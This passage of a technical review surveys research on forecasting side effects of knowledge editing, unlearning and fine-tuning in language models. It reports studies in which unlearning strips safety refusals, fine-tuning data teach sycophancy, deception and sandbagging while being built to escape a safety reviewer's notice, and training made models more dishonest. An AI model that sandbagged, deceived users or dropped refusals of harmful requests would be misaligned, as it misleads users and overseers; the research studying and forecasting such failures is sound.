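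Edited models can also do poorly on questions that combine several facts. In *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-J answered 12.3% of such questions correctly after one MEMIT edit, 8.1% after 1,000 and 1.8% after 3,000. The researchers instead stored the new facts outside the model and put the relevant ones in the prompt, along with worked examples of the reasoning. This method scored 80.1% with one edit and 79.9% with 3,000. Because it leaves the weights unchanged, stored facts can't damage answers to prompts that don't include them.

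### Representation shattering

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) propose a reason why editing can damage unrelated abilities. Models often arrange their representations of related concepts in a regular pattern, as with the months, which can form a ring. An edit that moves one concept can distort the whole pattern.

To test this, they trained a small two-layer model on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three different circular orders. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit:

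$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F},$$

where each $D$ is a table of distances and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every distance doubled, $R$ would be 1. When the researchers used ROME to correct the model's mistakes, $R$ explained 90.5% of the variance in the loss of accuracy.

An edit's side effects could be forecast beforehand from the distance between the old and new answers. The table shows the average effect of a false edit on facts that ROME was supposed to preserve.

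| Steps between old and new answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion $R$ | 1.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
| Change in accuracy, percentage points | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |

Most of the damage appeared between one step and two. The model was tiny, so we can't use the size of the loss to predict what one edit would do to a large language model. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. Larger errors broke up the ring of months more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test further, but the decline was gradual.

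Most facts don't have such an obvious order. For these, a developer could try using the distance between the base model's representations of the old and new answers to forecast the distortion. The developer could also apply the edit to a copy of the model and measure the distortion before deciding whether to keep the edit.

### Signs of collapse

The same measurement might give an early warning during a long series of edits. Tracking the distances between a fixed set of concepts, such as months and countries, needs no test questions or judge model. But in the experiments on Llama 3, distortion and poorer reasoning occurred together after 36 edits, which does not show that distortion comes first.

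*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that editing changed internal representations gradually as the number of edits grew, while unlearning caused sudden shifts once the amount of data passed a threshold. Gradual changes are easier to extrapolate from the first few batches of edits, but answers may still go wrong suddenly, because a model keeps giving the same answer until another becomes more likely. Retesting the earliest edits after each batch would show whether later edits have begun to overwrite them.

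Testing only with factual questions could miss some early effects, such as the increased tendency to justify harm that Pope and colleagues found after ten ROME edits. None of the measures above would have predicted that specific change.

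## Forecasting the side effects of deleting knowledge

Deleting knowledge, unlike editing a fact, does not specify what the model should answer afterwards. The measured damage therefore depends on whether the developer compares the result with the model before the deletion or with a model retrained without the deleted data.

Suppose a publisher withdraws its articles on malaria, and the developer tests four models on 100 questions about other tropical diseases.

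| Model | Correct answers | Compared with the original | Compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 0 | +20 |
| Retrained without the articles | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| Unlearned with method A | 85 | −5 | +15 |
| Unlearned with method B | 60 | −30 | −10 |

The retrained model does worse than the original because the malaria articles also taught the original about mosquitoes and fevers. Method A does almost as well as the original, but it answers 15 more questions correctly than the retrained model, which suggests that the articles still influence it. Method B lost 30 correct answers, but retraining without the articles would have lost 20, so Method B's excess damage is 10 answers.

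Users notice any loss of performance relative to the original model, whatever the cause. For a privacy request, a model retrained without the deleted data is the better baseline. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, point out that with offensive or biased material, developers may instead want the model to do as badly as possible on the deleted data, which can mean doing much worse than a retrained model would. Because retraining takes so much compute, the studies of language models below measure damage relative to the original model.

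### How deletion methods spread damage

*Gradient ascent* is ordinary training in reverse: it changes the weights to raise the loss on the deleted text. This reverses the sign of the first-order estimate, so the method does the most harm to the retained examples that training on the deleted text would help. The loss has no upper limit, so the damage can keep growing until the developer stops training. A variant called gradient difference also trains on retained examples to limit the damage.

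*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushes less hard as the model forgets. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model now gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability it gave at the start. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}},$$

where the developer chooses $\beta$. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it has dropped to 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely.

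Random labeling trains the model to give arbitrary answers to the deleted examples, and its answers to similar examples drift toward arbitrary ones too. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) instead trains the model so that one layer's activations move toward a random direction on unwanted text but keep their old values on retained text. This puts retained text at risk if the layer represents it much like the deleted text.

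Influence-based updates compute the whole weight change at once, using the formula for removing a training example. The result is meant to approximate the model that retraining without the deleted data would produce, so side effects come from errors in the formula, for example when the curvature is inaccurate or the deletion is too large for a linear estimate.

### Excess damage near the deleted data

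Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, used retraining as the yardstick to find out which retained examples suffer. They first worked out the effect of gradient ascent in a linear model with squared loss. Let $x_f$ be the deleted input and $x_q$ a retained one:

1. Each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$, so the error grows exponentially.
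2. The output for the retained example moves by a share $x_q\cdot x_f/\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ of the movement on the deleted one.
3. With many training examples, the average excess loss compared with retraining is therefore proportional to $(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$.

If all inputs have length 1, deletion does nine times as much excess damage to a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one as to an example with a cosine of 0.3. Gradient ascent pushes the model toward a wrong answer, so it does the most damage to the examples closest to the deleted one, whereas learning two compatible tasks does the most damage at intermediate similarity.

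Dolgova and Stich then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and deleted half of the training photographs of couches. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs. "Local teacher" is their method, which replaces random labels with the predictions of a small network trained only on the retained images closest to the deleted ones.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
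|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence-based update | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points over all retained images but by 33 points on the retained couches. It affected the couches to be kept and the couches to be forgotten almost equally. Retraining produced a model that recognized only half of the new couches, and only 17.8% of them when the researchers deleted 90% of the couch photographs. With that same deletion, gradient ascent scored 16.0% on new couches, so it did almost no more damage there than retraining. But it scored only 32.4% on the retained training couches, compared with 98.8% for retraining.

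Across the whole dataset, the gap from retraining was larger for images more similar to the deleted ones. But the same method could have very different effects on different classes. When the influence-based update was used to delete half of a class, the model still recognized 97.6% of the retained apples but none of the retained oak trees. Testing the method only on apples would therefore have led to a badly wrong forecast for oak trees. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so the exact figures are weak evidence about language models.

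Some of this damage is avoidable. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, then deleted aquarium fish from the "fish" group. After deletion with a method called DELETE, accuracy was 98.4% on the other 19 groups but only 3.6% on the four remaining kinds of fish. With SalUn, it was 86.4% and 52.3%. Their own method deletes first, then repairs the related examples without undoing the deletion. It kept accuracy above 98% on both, while the network misclassified every deleted training image.

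They found a similar pattern in a small text classifier that had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. SalUn removed most of that error but lowered accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people from 97.8% to 60.8%. Accuracy on other sentences fell only from 92.3% to 85.3%, so an average over all retained text would have hidden most of the harm.

Training on retained examples can also hide damage. In Dolgova and Stich's analysis of random labeling, extra training on all the retained data can restore the right outputs for those examples but leave errors on new examples near the deleted ones. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found a similar effect in Llama 3.2 3B after using NPO to delete knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Accuracy on the related questions used in training rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while accuracy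 on new related questions fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. A forecast must therefore be tested on retained examples that were not used in training.

### What counts as near in a language model

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) deleted facts about well-known people from a model and measured how much its answers to retained questions changed. Answers changed more when the question's representation was closer to the deleted set. The ranking of questions by distance barely changed during unlearning, with a rank correlation of 0.998, so a developer can measure the distances once at the start. Training more often on the closest retained examples raised the retention score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another.

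A question can be close to the deleted facts in wording as well as in topic. Peleg and colleagues also tested questions that shared only a sentence pattern or a word with those facts. One was how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters, which has the same pattern as a question about how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Another was about the depth of Challenger Deep, in the Pacific, which shares the word "Challenger" with the shuttle's name. The table shows accuracy before and after deletion.

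| Retained questions | Original | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Closely related topics | 36.0% | 13.6% | 20.8% | 37.6% |
| More distant topics | 47.6% | 18.8% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Same sentence pattern | 36.0% | 6.0% | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| Shared word | 70.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| General knowledge | 86.0% | 64.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% |

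A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed nearly all the damage from NPO. RMU looks gentler than the others, but it deleted much less. After RMU, the model still revealed every fact when a question described the disaster and asked for its name. A fair comparison between methods has to hold the amount of forgetting fixed.

The retained training data mattered as much as the method. In the runs above, that data did not include questions with shared words or patterns. Peleg and colleagues added such questions and a wider range of topics. With these additions, average accuracy on separate retained questions after gradient difference was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% without them and 51.1% for the original model. A forecast therefore has to specify both the retained and the deleted data.

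*RippleBench* measures how far each unlearning method's damage usually reaches. To build it, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) started from a test of dangerous biological knowledge, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from its topics, and had a language model write 352,961 questions about them. They tested eight versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different unlearning method. Accuracy dropped most near the deleted topics and, for nearly all methods, recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth with the ELM method, but the gradient difference and TAR methods caused large drops at every distance.

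The curves were nearly identical for four families of base model. If this holds more widely, a developer could use a method's curve from one model to forecast average damage in another. The curve would not show which topics at a given distance would be damaged most.

### Entanglement as a cause

In these results, topics closer to the deleted one suffer more damage, but closeness may not be the cause. Nearby topics may also be rarer in the training data or harder to learn, and either could make them easier to damage. A stronger test would delete the same data in the same way from models that differ only in how much they mix knowledge of the deleted topic with knowledge of nearby ones.

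Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, came close to this. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7% of the text. For the last part of training, they used a procedure that separates biology from other knowledge:

1. On biology articles, only a small set of weights could change. In each layer, it consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units.
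2. On a random tenth of the other articles, the model had to make its predictions with that set switched off, and only the remaining weights could change.
3. On the rest, all weights trained normally.

The six models differed in the share of training steps that used this procedure, which was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. By three measures of overlap between representations, biology became more separate as the share rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

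The researchers then deleted biology from every model with three methods and compared how much loss rose on retained articles once loss on biology had risen by the same amount in each model. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the rise on retained articles was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third method, which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their old values, the rise was about 1.3 times smaller, and the error bars overlapped.

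All six models had the same data and deletion methods, so differences between topics cannot explain these results. The researchers also set the degree of separation themselves instead of finding it in existing models. This makes the experiment good causal evidence that something about how a model organizes its knowledge affects the damage.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models, so it does not fully isolate the effect of entanglement. The procedure also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which could make that knowledge easier to remove even without any change in overlap.

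The measures of overlap were also better at separating two groups of models than at ranking all six. With weighted gradient ascent, the models formed one group at 40% or below and another at 60% or above. With RMU, the 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones. For two of the methods, articles on neighboring subjects such as medicine and chemistry followed the same order as other retained articles, but the results for RMU were less clear. The experiment does not show how much entanglement varies among ordinary large models, so it is unclear how much a developer would gain by measuring it.

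### Forecasts made before deletion

Gradients can show whether a small deletion step must harm the retained data. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the average gradients on the deleted and retained data. A step perpendicular to the retained gradient leaves the average retained loss unchanged to first order, and can still raise the loss on the deleted data by $\sin\theta$ times the largest rise possible for a step of that length. If $\theta$ is less than 90°, any step of the same length that raises the deleted loss by more than this also raises the retained loss. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, prove an equivalent rule based on the dot product of the two gradients.

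For example, if the gradients have a cosine of 0.8, $\sin\theta$ is 0.6, so the developer can get up to 60% of the maximum effect from a step without raising the average retained loss. But the rule covers only one small step, and the gradients change as unlearning continues. The average can also stay the same despite damage to a few close neighbors if gains elsewhere offset it.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested forecasts of complete unlearning runs. They built 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages from ten topics. They deleted each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens. They measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

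Deleting passages from Llama with gradient ascent raised perplexity 5.2-fold on average on those passages, 3.8-fold on others about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on passages about other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the three groups of passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively, so the large rise in perplexity on other topics came with only a small loss of accuracy.

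Su and colleagues tried to predict how much of the effect reaches another set of passages:

$$\text{damage ratio} = \frac{\log(\text{rise in perplexity on the other passages})}{\log(\text{rise in perplexity on the deleted passages})}.$$

If a developer plans to raise perplexity on the deleted text fivefold and the predicted ratio is 0.5, the forecast is that perplexity on the other text will rise by a factor of $5^{0.5}$, or about 2.2. The predictor uses 80 properties of the two sets of text, such as their lengths, their variety and the distance between their average embeddings, and needs no gradients from the model.

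The researchers fitted three kinds of predictor to runs on nine topics and tested them on the tenth. For each combination of model and deletion method, the predictor that did best in cross-validation on the nine topics explained between 50% and 87% of the variance on the tenth. This is strong for a forecast from text alone, but it comes from a single new topic. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the predictor explained 87% of the variance in cross-validation but only 50% on the new topic.

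How well the predictor ranks the risks is less certain, because the paper gives conflicting figures. One analysis reports rank correlations as high as 0.93, but another, for Llama under what the paper describes as the same cross-validation, reports only 0.54 to 0.59. In the second analysis, the distance between the average embeddings alone did just as well for UNDIAL (0.60) but worse for gradient ascent (0.43) and NPO (0.35).

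A developer also needs records of earlier deletions to fit such a predictor. Su and colleagues used 90 runs for each combination of model and method. They measured damage relative to the original model, so the forecast does not separate the damage that retraining would also have caused from the excess.

Dolgova and Stich use a check that takes less compute and needs no records. They take one gradient-ascent step on a copy of the model, group the retained examples by similarity to the deleted data, and measure how much accuracy falls in each group. In their image classifier, accuracy fell most in the groups most similar to the deleted data. They used the result to decide how many neighbors to protect, but did not test how well it predicted the final damage.

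### Misalignment after unlearning

Unlearning can also remove a behavior, such as refusing a certain kind of request. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used NPO to make two models stop refusing prompts about either cybersecurity or general safety. Unlike the fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment in Betley's experiments, NPO required no examples of harmful answers. The table shows how often Mistral 7B refused prompts in several categories before and after it unlearned safety refusals. For the last column, the researchers also trained the model on retained refusals from the other categories.

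| Category | Original | After unlearning | With retained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |

Refusals fell as sharply for bias as for the target, even though the model's MMLU score dropped only from 59.1% to 58.0%. The researchers had chosen a checkpoint where this score was still close to the original. Adding retained refusals fully restored refusals for cybersecurity but recovered only 17 of the 57 points lost for bias. These figures measure willingness to answer, which is a narrower kind of misalignment than the hostile statements in Betley's study.

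Mushtaq and colleagues also looked in the original model for signs that could predict side effects. They computed a direction for each target category at layer 5 and compared it with the representations of prompts from the other categories. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, and unlearning cybersecurity refusals mainly reduced refusals on safety prompts, from 94% to 64%. The safety direction was similar to prompts from every other category, and unlearning safety refusals did wider damage.

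Refusals of toxic prompts barely changed in Mistral despite the overlap, so the match is not perfect. The comparison covers only two target categories and includes no numerical forecast, so it cannot show how often the warning would be right. A developer could still use the warning to decide which refusals to test first and which to include in the retained data.

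## Having a language model read the data and forecast

A language model can read training data and guess how it will change a model, just as a person who reads a thousand flattering answers can guess that training on them will make a model more flattering. This method needs no gradients or activations, so it also works for models available only as an online service. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench to measure how good such forecasts are.

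### The benchmark

AlignmentForecastBench has over 5,000 questions. Each names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy or deception, and asks whether training on the data will make that failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 16 failure modes and 32 datasets, each with 1,000 examples:

- Ten datasets teach one failure in one subject, such as sycophancy in business advice or sandbagging (deliberately poor work) in coding. GPT-4o wrote the answers. GPT-5 kept those that showed the failure but that a safety reviewer would be unlikely to flag.
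- Six contain harmless questions and answers on subjects such as geography and law.
- Sixteen are samples of two real chat datasets, Dolci and UltraChat. In ten of them, bad answers make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

To measure a failure, the researchers ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. Each question has four options, one of which is misaligned. In one question, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the sycophantic option praises their instinct. The failure rate is the share of answers in which the model picks the misaligned option.

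A failure counts as having emerged only if the rise in this rate passes two tests:

1. The rise is statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each question's rate before and after training.
2. The rise exceeds a floor, $\tau = \hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$. Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rises that the six harmless datasets caused in the same model. The researchers choose $K$ for each model so that at most 5% of harmless fine-tunes pass by accident.

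The floor is necessary because, with 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. For example, if $K$ is 2 and harmless data raises a model's rate by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the floor is 1.3 points.

For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine datasets, so a forecaster had to predict how a stronger model would respond to unfamiliar data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, or 22%.

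### Asking directly

The researchers gave 17 frontier models a definition of the failure, 100 training examples, a description of the target model and the rule for deciding whether the failure had emerged, then asked for the probability that it would. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Longer excerpts did not help the two models tested with them, so a lack of examples is probably not the main problem.

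A simple combination of four signals did much better. The table compares it with other forecasters, including Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| How often each failure emerged in earlier runs | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, asked directly | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on its own successful reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
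| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The regression's Brier score is 23% lower than the score from always forecasting the test set's base rate. Much of this gain comes from knowing which failures are common. Looking up each failure's past frequency lowers the score from 0.173 to 0.153, and gives a higher AUROC than any frontier model achieved when asked directly.

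The published uncertainty of about ±0.03 in the regression's AUROC is probably too small. It was calculated as if the 426 questions were independent, but they come from only 27 fine-tuned models, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. Across 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

### The four signals

The forecaster collects its signals before training the target model on the new data:

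- **The failure's base rate, $\alpha$,** is how often that failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Coherence, $\gamma$,** measures how deliberately the data seem to push toward the failure. GPT-5 samples roughly 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some examples, then gives a score from 0 to 100. The forecaster averages five such scores.
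- **Broad spillover, $B$,** is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failures. It reflects the finding that data teaching one kind of bad behavior often cause others.
- **Susceptibility, $b$,** is the target model's failure rate before fine-tuning.

With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average in the training records, the forecast $p$ is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b.$$

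If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if $\gamma$ and $B$ are each one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if $\alpha$ is too.

$B$ is the highest of the $\gamma$ scores, so the two have a correlation of 0.97, and the regression can shift weight between them without changing its forecasts much. The negative weight on $\gamma$ is therefore not evidence that deliberate bad behavior in the data lowers the risk. Removing either one slightly improved the AUROC. The small negative weight on $b$ is largely due to the benchmark scoring the gain over the failure rate before training, so that a higher starting rate leaves a smaller measured gain. The starting rates were around 3%, so the models were not close to a ceiling.

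The researchers refitted the regression with different signals. They used only the training records for this comparison, so the full version scores 0.797 instead of 0.801.

| Signals | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within one failure mode | AUROC within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| $\alpha$, $b$ | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| $\alpha$, $b$, $B$ | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |
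| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Removing $\alpha$ from the full version lowered its AUROC to 0.655, the largest loss from removing any one signal. For a developer who has already chosen a dataset and wants to know which failures to test for, past frequencies provide most of the forecast's accuracy, and reading the data adds almost nothing. But $\alpha$ is the same for every dataset, so it cannot show which of two datasets is more likely to cause sycophancy. Reading the data helps with that comparison, raising the AUROC within a failure mode from 0.70 to about 0.80.

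The forecaster has little information about the target model, because only $b$ differs between models and its effect is small. In the training records, differences in how particular models responded to particular datasets accounted for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes, although some of that is noise. A method that mainly judges the dataset cannot predict most of this variation.

### Good rankings and poor probabilities

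GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the questions almost as well as the regression when it had the same four signals. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of a constant forecast. If a forecaster gives each case in a group a 60% chance of going wrong and only 30% do, this miscalibration adds $(0.6 - 0.3)^2 = 0.09$ to the group's average Brier score, however well the forecaster ranks that group against others.

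The regression had learned from 2,336 earlier outcomes how to turn the signals into a probability, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had to guess. Its prompt also described the floor for harmless drift without giving the number for the target model. The regression didn't have that number either, but it had learned from outcomes that already reflected the floor. Chen and colleagues did not test how much this mattered. A developer with records of past runs could keep a language model's ranking and use the records to correct its probabilities.

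Training on past outcomes also improved both of Inkling's scores. Training Inkling on its own reasoning improved the Brier score less and did not improve the AUROC. The comparison is slightly unfair because only 12% of the reasoning examples were cases where a failure emerged, about half the normal rate. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to a good forecast, and Inkling rarely predicted that a failure would emerge.

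### Self-forecasts and evidence from other models

When Chen and colleagues asked the target models to forecast their own failures after training, the AUROC was 0.45, slightly below chance. The target models were weaker than the frontier forecasters, so they may have been worse at forecasting in general.

Results from other models are more useful. Three frontier models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when they were shown, for each question, what had happened when weaker models trained on the same data. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, and adding more than about seven gave no further benefit. A developer could therefore fine-tune one small model as a trial and give the result to the forecaster.

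In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) also found that other models gave the best forecasts. They fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits, including cooperation, risk-taking and narcissism, using 50 example answers per trait. They then measured how each fine-tune changed the other traits and compared several ways of predicting those changes.

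| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tune on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of other fine-tunes on the same model | 0.58 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

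Giving the model an instruction takes almost no compute and predicted the changes much better than Claude did. For example, a developer could tell the base model to be cooperative, run the safety tests, and treat any decline as a warning that training for cooperation may have the same effect. But the instruction has to describe what the data teach, which is difficult when the flaw in the data is hidden.

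Some of the changes were hard to guess. Training on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, although a forecast based on human personality research predicted the opposite. Many changes had little to do with the chosen trait. On average, fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B toward its version from before chat training, which a forecaster who thinks only about what the data teach would miss. Hunter and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the unpredicted variation may be due to chance.

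The weak self-forecasts in both studies fit the finding in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) that language models' self-descriptions are generic. On one test in that paper, training models to predict their own behavior made their self-descriptions more accurate. But the training also made the models more typical, so the average behavior of other models became a better forecast of theirs.

### Filtering the data with the forecasts

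Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean training data. The forecaster predicts failures, and a classifier deletes the examples that show them. The two steps repeat until no forecast is higher than it is for harmless data.

The first test used a mixture in which half the examples were bad. Adding the forecasts raised the classifier's F1 from 0.66 to 0.75 and the share of sandbagging examples it found from 2% to 21%. Part of the original weakness came from the wording of the classifier's instructions, since more neutral wording raised that share to 9% without forecasts.

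They then filtered 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, removing 244. As a control, they instead removed 244 at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | Rise with all data | Rise after forecast-based filtering | Rise after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
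| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

Filtering reduced misalignment in all three models, but in GPT-4.1 removing data at random reduced it more. In Qwen3.5-4B, random removal doubled the rise in misalignment, and it is hard to see why losing a random quarter of the data would do this. Results may vary a lot between training runs, in which case the benefit of filtering is uncertain too. The case for filtering is stronger when there is more to remove. When sycophantic answers made up 10% of the data, filtering cut the rise by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

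Filtering the data showed no clear benefit in conversations. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model talks at length to the model being tested and another grades how concerning its behavior is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the UltraChat data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. Even with 1,500 conversations per version, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was indistinguishable from zero. In shorter conversations, the model trained on filtered data did no better than the one trained on all the data.

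Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to conversation. It also judges whole datasets, while a filter has to judge single examples. Similarly, the language-model judge in the OLMo 3 study found nearly all the planted financial advice but could not prevent most of the behaviors that appeared after ordinary chat training.

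### How far the benchmark's results extend

A developer's real training set may be far larger than 1,000 examples, and the benchmark includes no reinforcement learning. The researchers also created the bad data themselves, whereas nobody planted the flaw in the business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. GPT-5 checked that the bad answers showed the intended failure and later looked for failures in the finished datasets. GPT-4o wrote both the bad answers and the multiple-choice questions. These overlaps could make the failures easier to detect or measure than those in data from other sources.

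The forecasts also do not include the size of a failure. Of the failures that emerged after training on data other than the six harmless datasets, 15% were rises of less than one percentage point. A forecast of 70% is therefore an estimated 70% chance of a detectable rise on a multiple-choice test, which may be too small for users to notice.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Forecasting a side effect is a special case of forecasting an experiment's result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time. After being trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, it chose correctly 77% of the time on 1,585 pairs that included newer work.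 Training it on its own written reasoning did not help. Inkling likewise gained more from past outcomes than from its own reasoning.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five expert researchers, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished ideas it was right in 21 of 33 cases, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. These small tests are weaker evidence than the large one, but they make it less likely that the system had simply seen the answers.

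Newer work suggests that training models to forecast still helps, although they are getting better at it without special training. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict the results of machine-learning programs beat two much larger models that were only prompted. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models predict the scores of planned experiments. The models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

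Fine-tuning may be especially difficult to forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol looked at sets of training runs that were 20% complete and chose which to continue. For pretraining, its choices reached nearly the best final loss with 33.5% and 42.6% less compute than continuing the runs that were ahead at that point. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its choices were no better than continuing the runs that were ahead. These forecasts were about success on the intended task, for which a partial run gives direct evidence, while it often gives much less evidence about side effects.

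### Reading preference data through the model's own features

A language model that reads the data may miss patterns that the trained model will learn. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal features instead. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

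The method works as follows:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each pair, and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. One group, for example, responds to discussion of Judaism and Christianity.
3. For each pair $i$ and feature group $m$, subtract the share of the group's features active in the rejected answer from the share active in the chosen one. Call the result $u_{i,m}$. If three of four features are active in the chosen answer and one in the rejected answer, $u_{i,m}$ is 0.5.
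4. Sort the pairs into clusters $B_k$ with similar content, and compare each cluster with the rest of the data:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}.$$

A large positive value predicts that training will strengthen those features on that kind of content. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data removes general differences, such as chosen answers being longer.

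Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's preference data and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predicted changes in features explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes. A version of the method that looks for changes on particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

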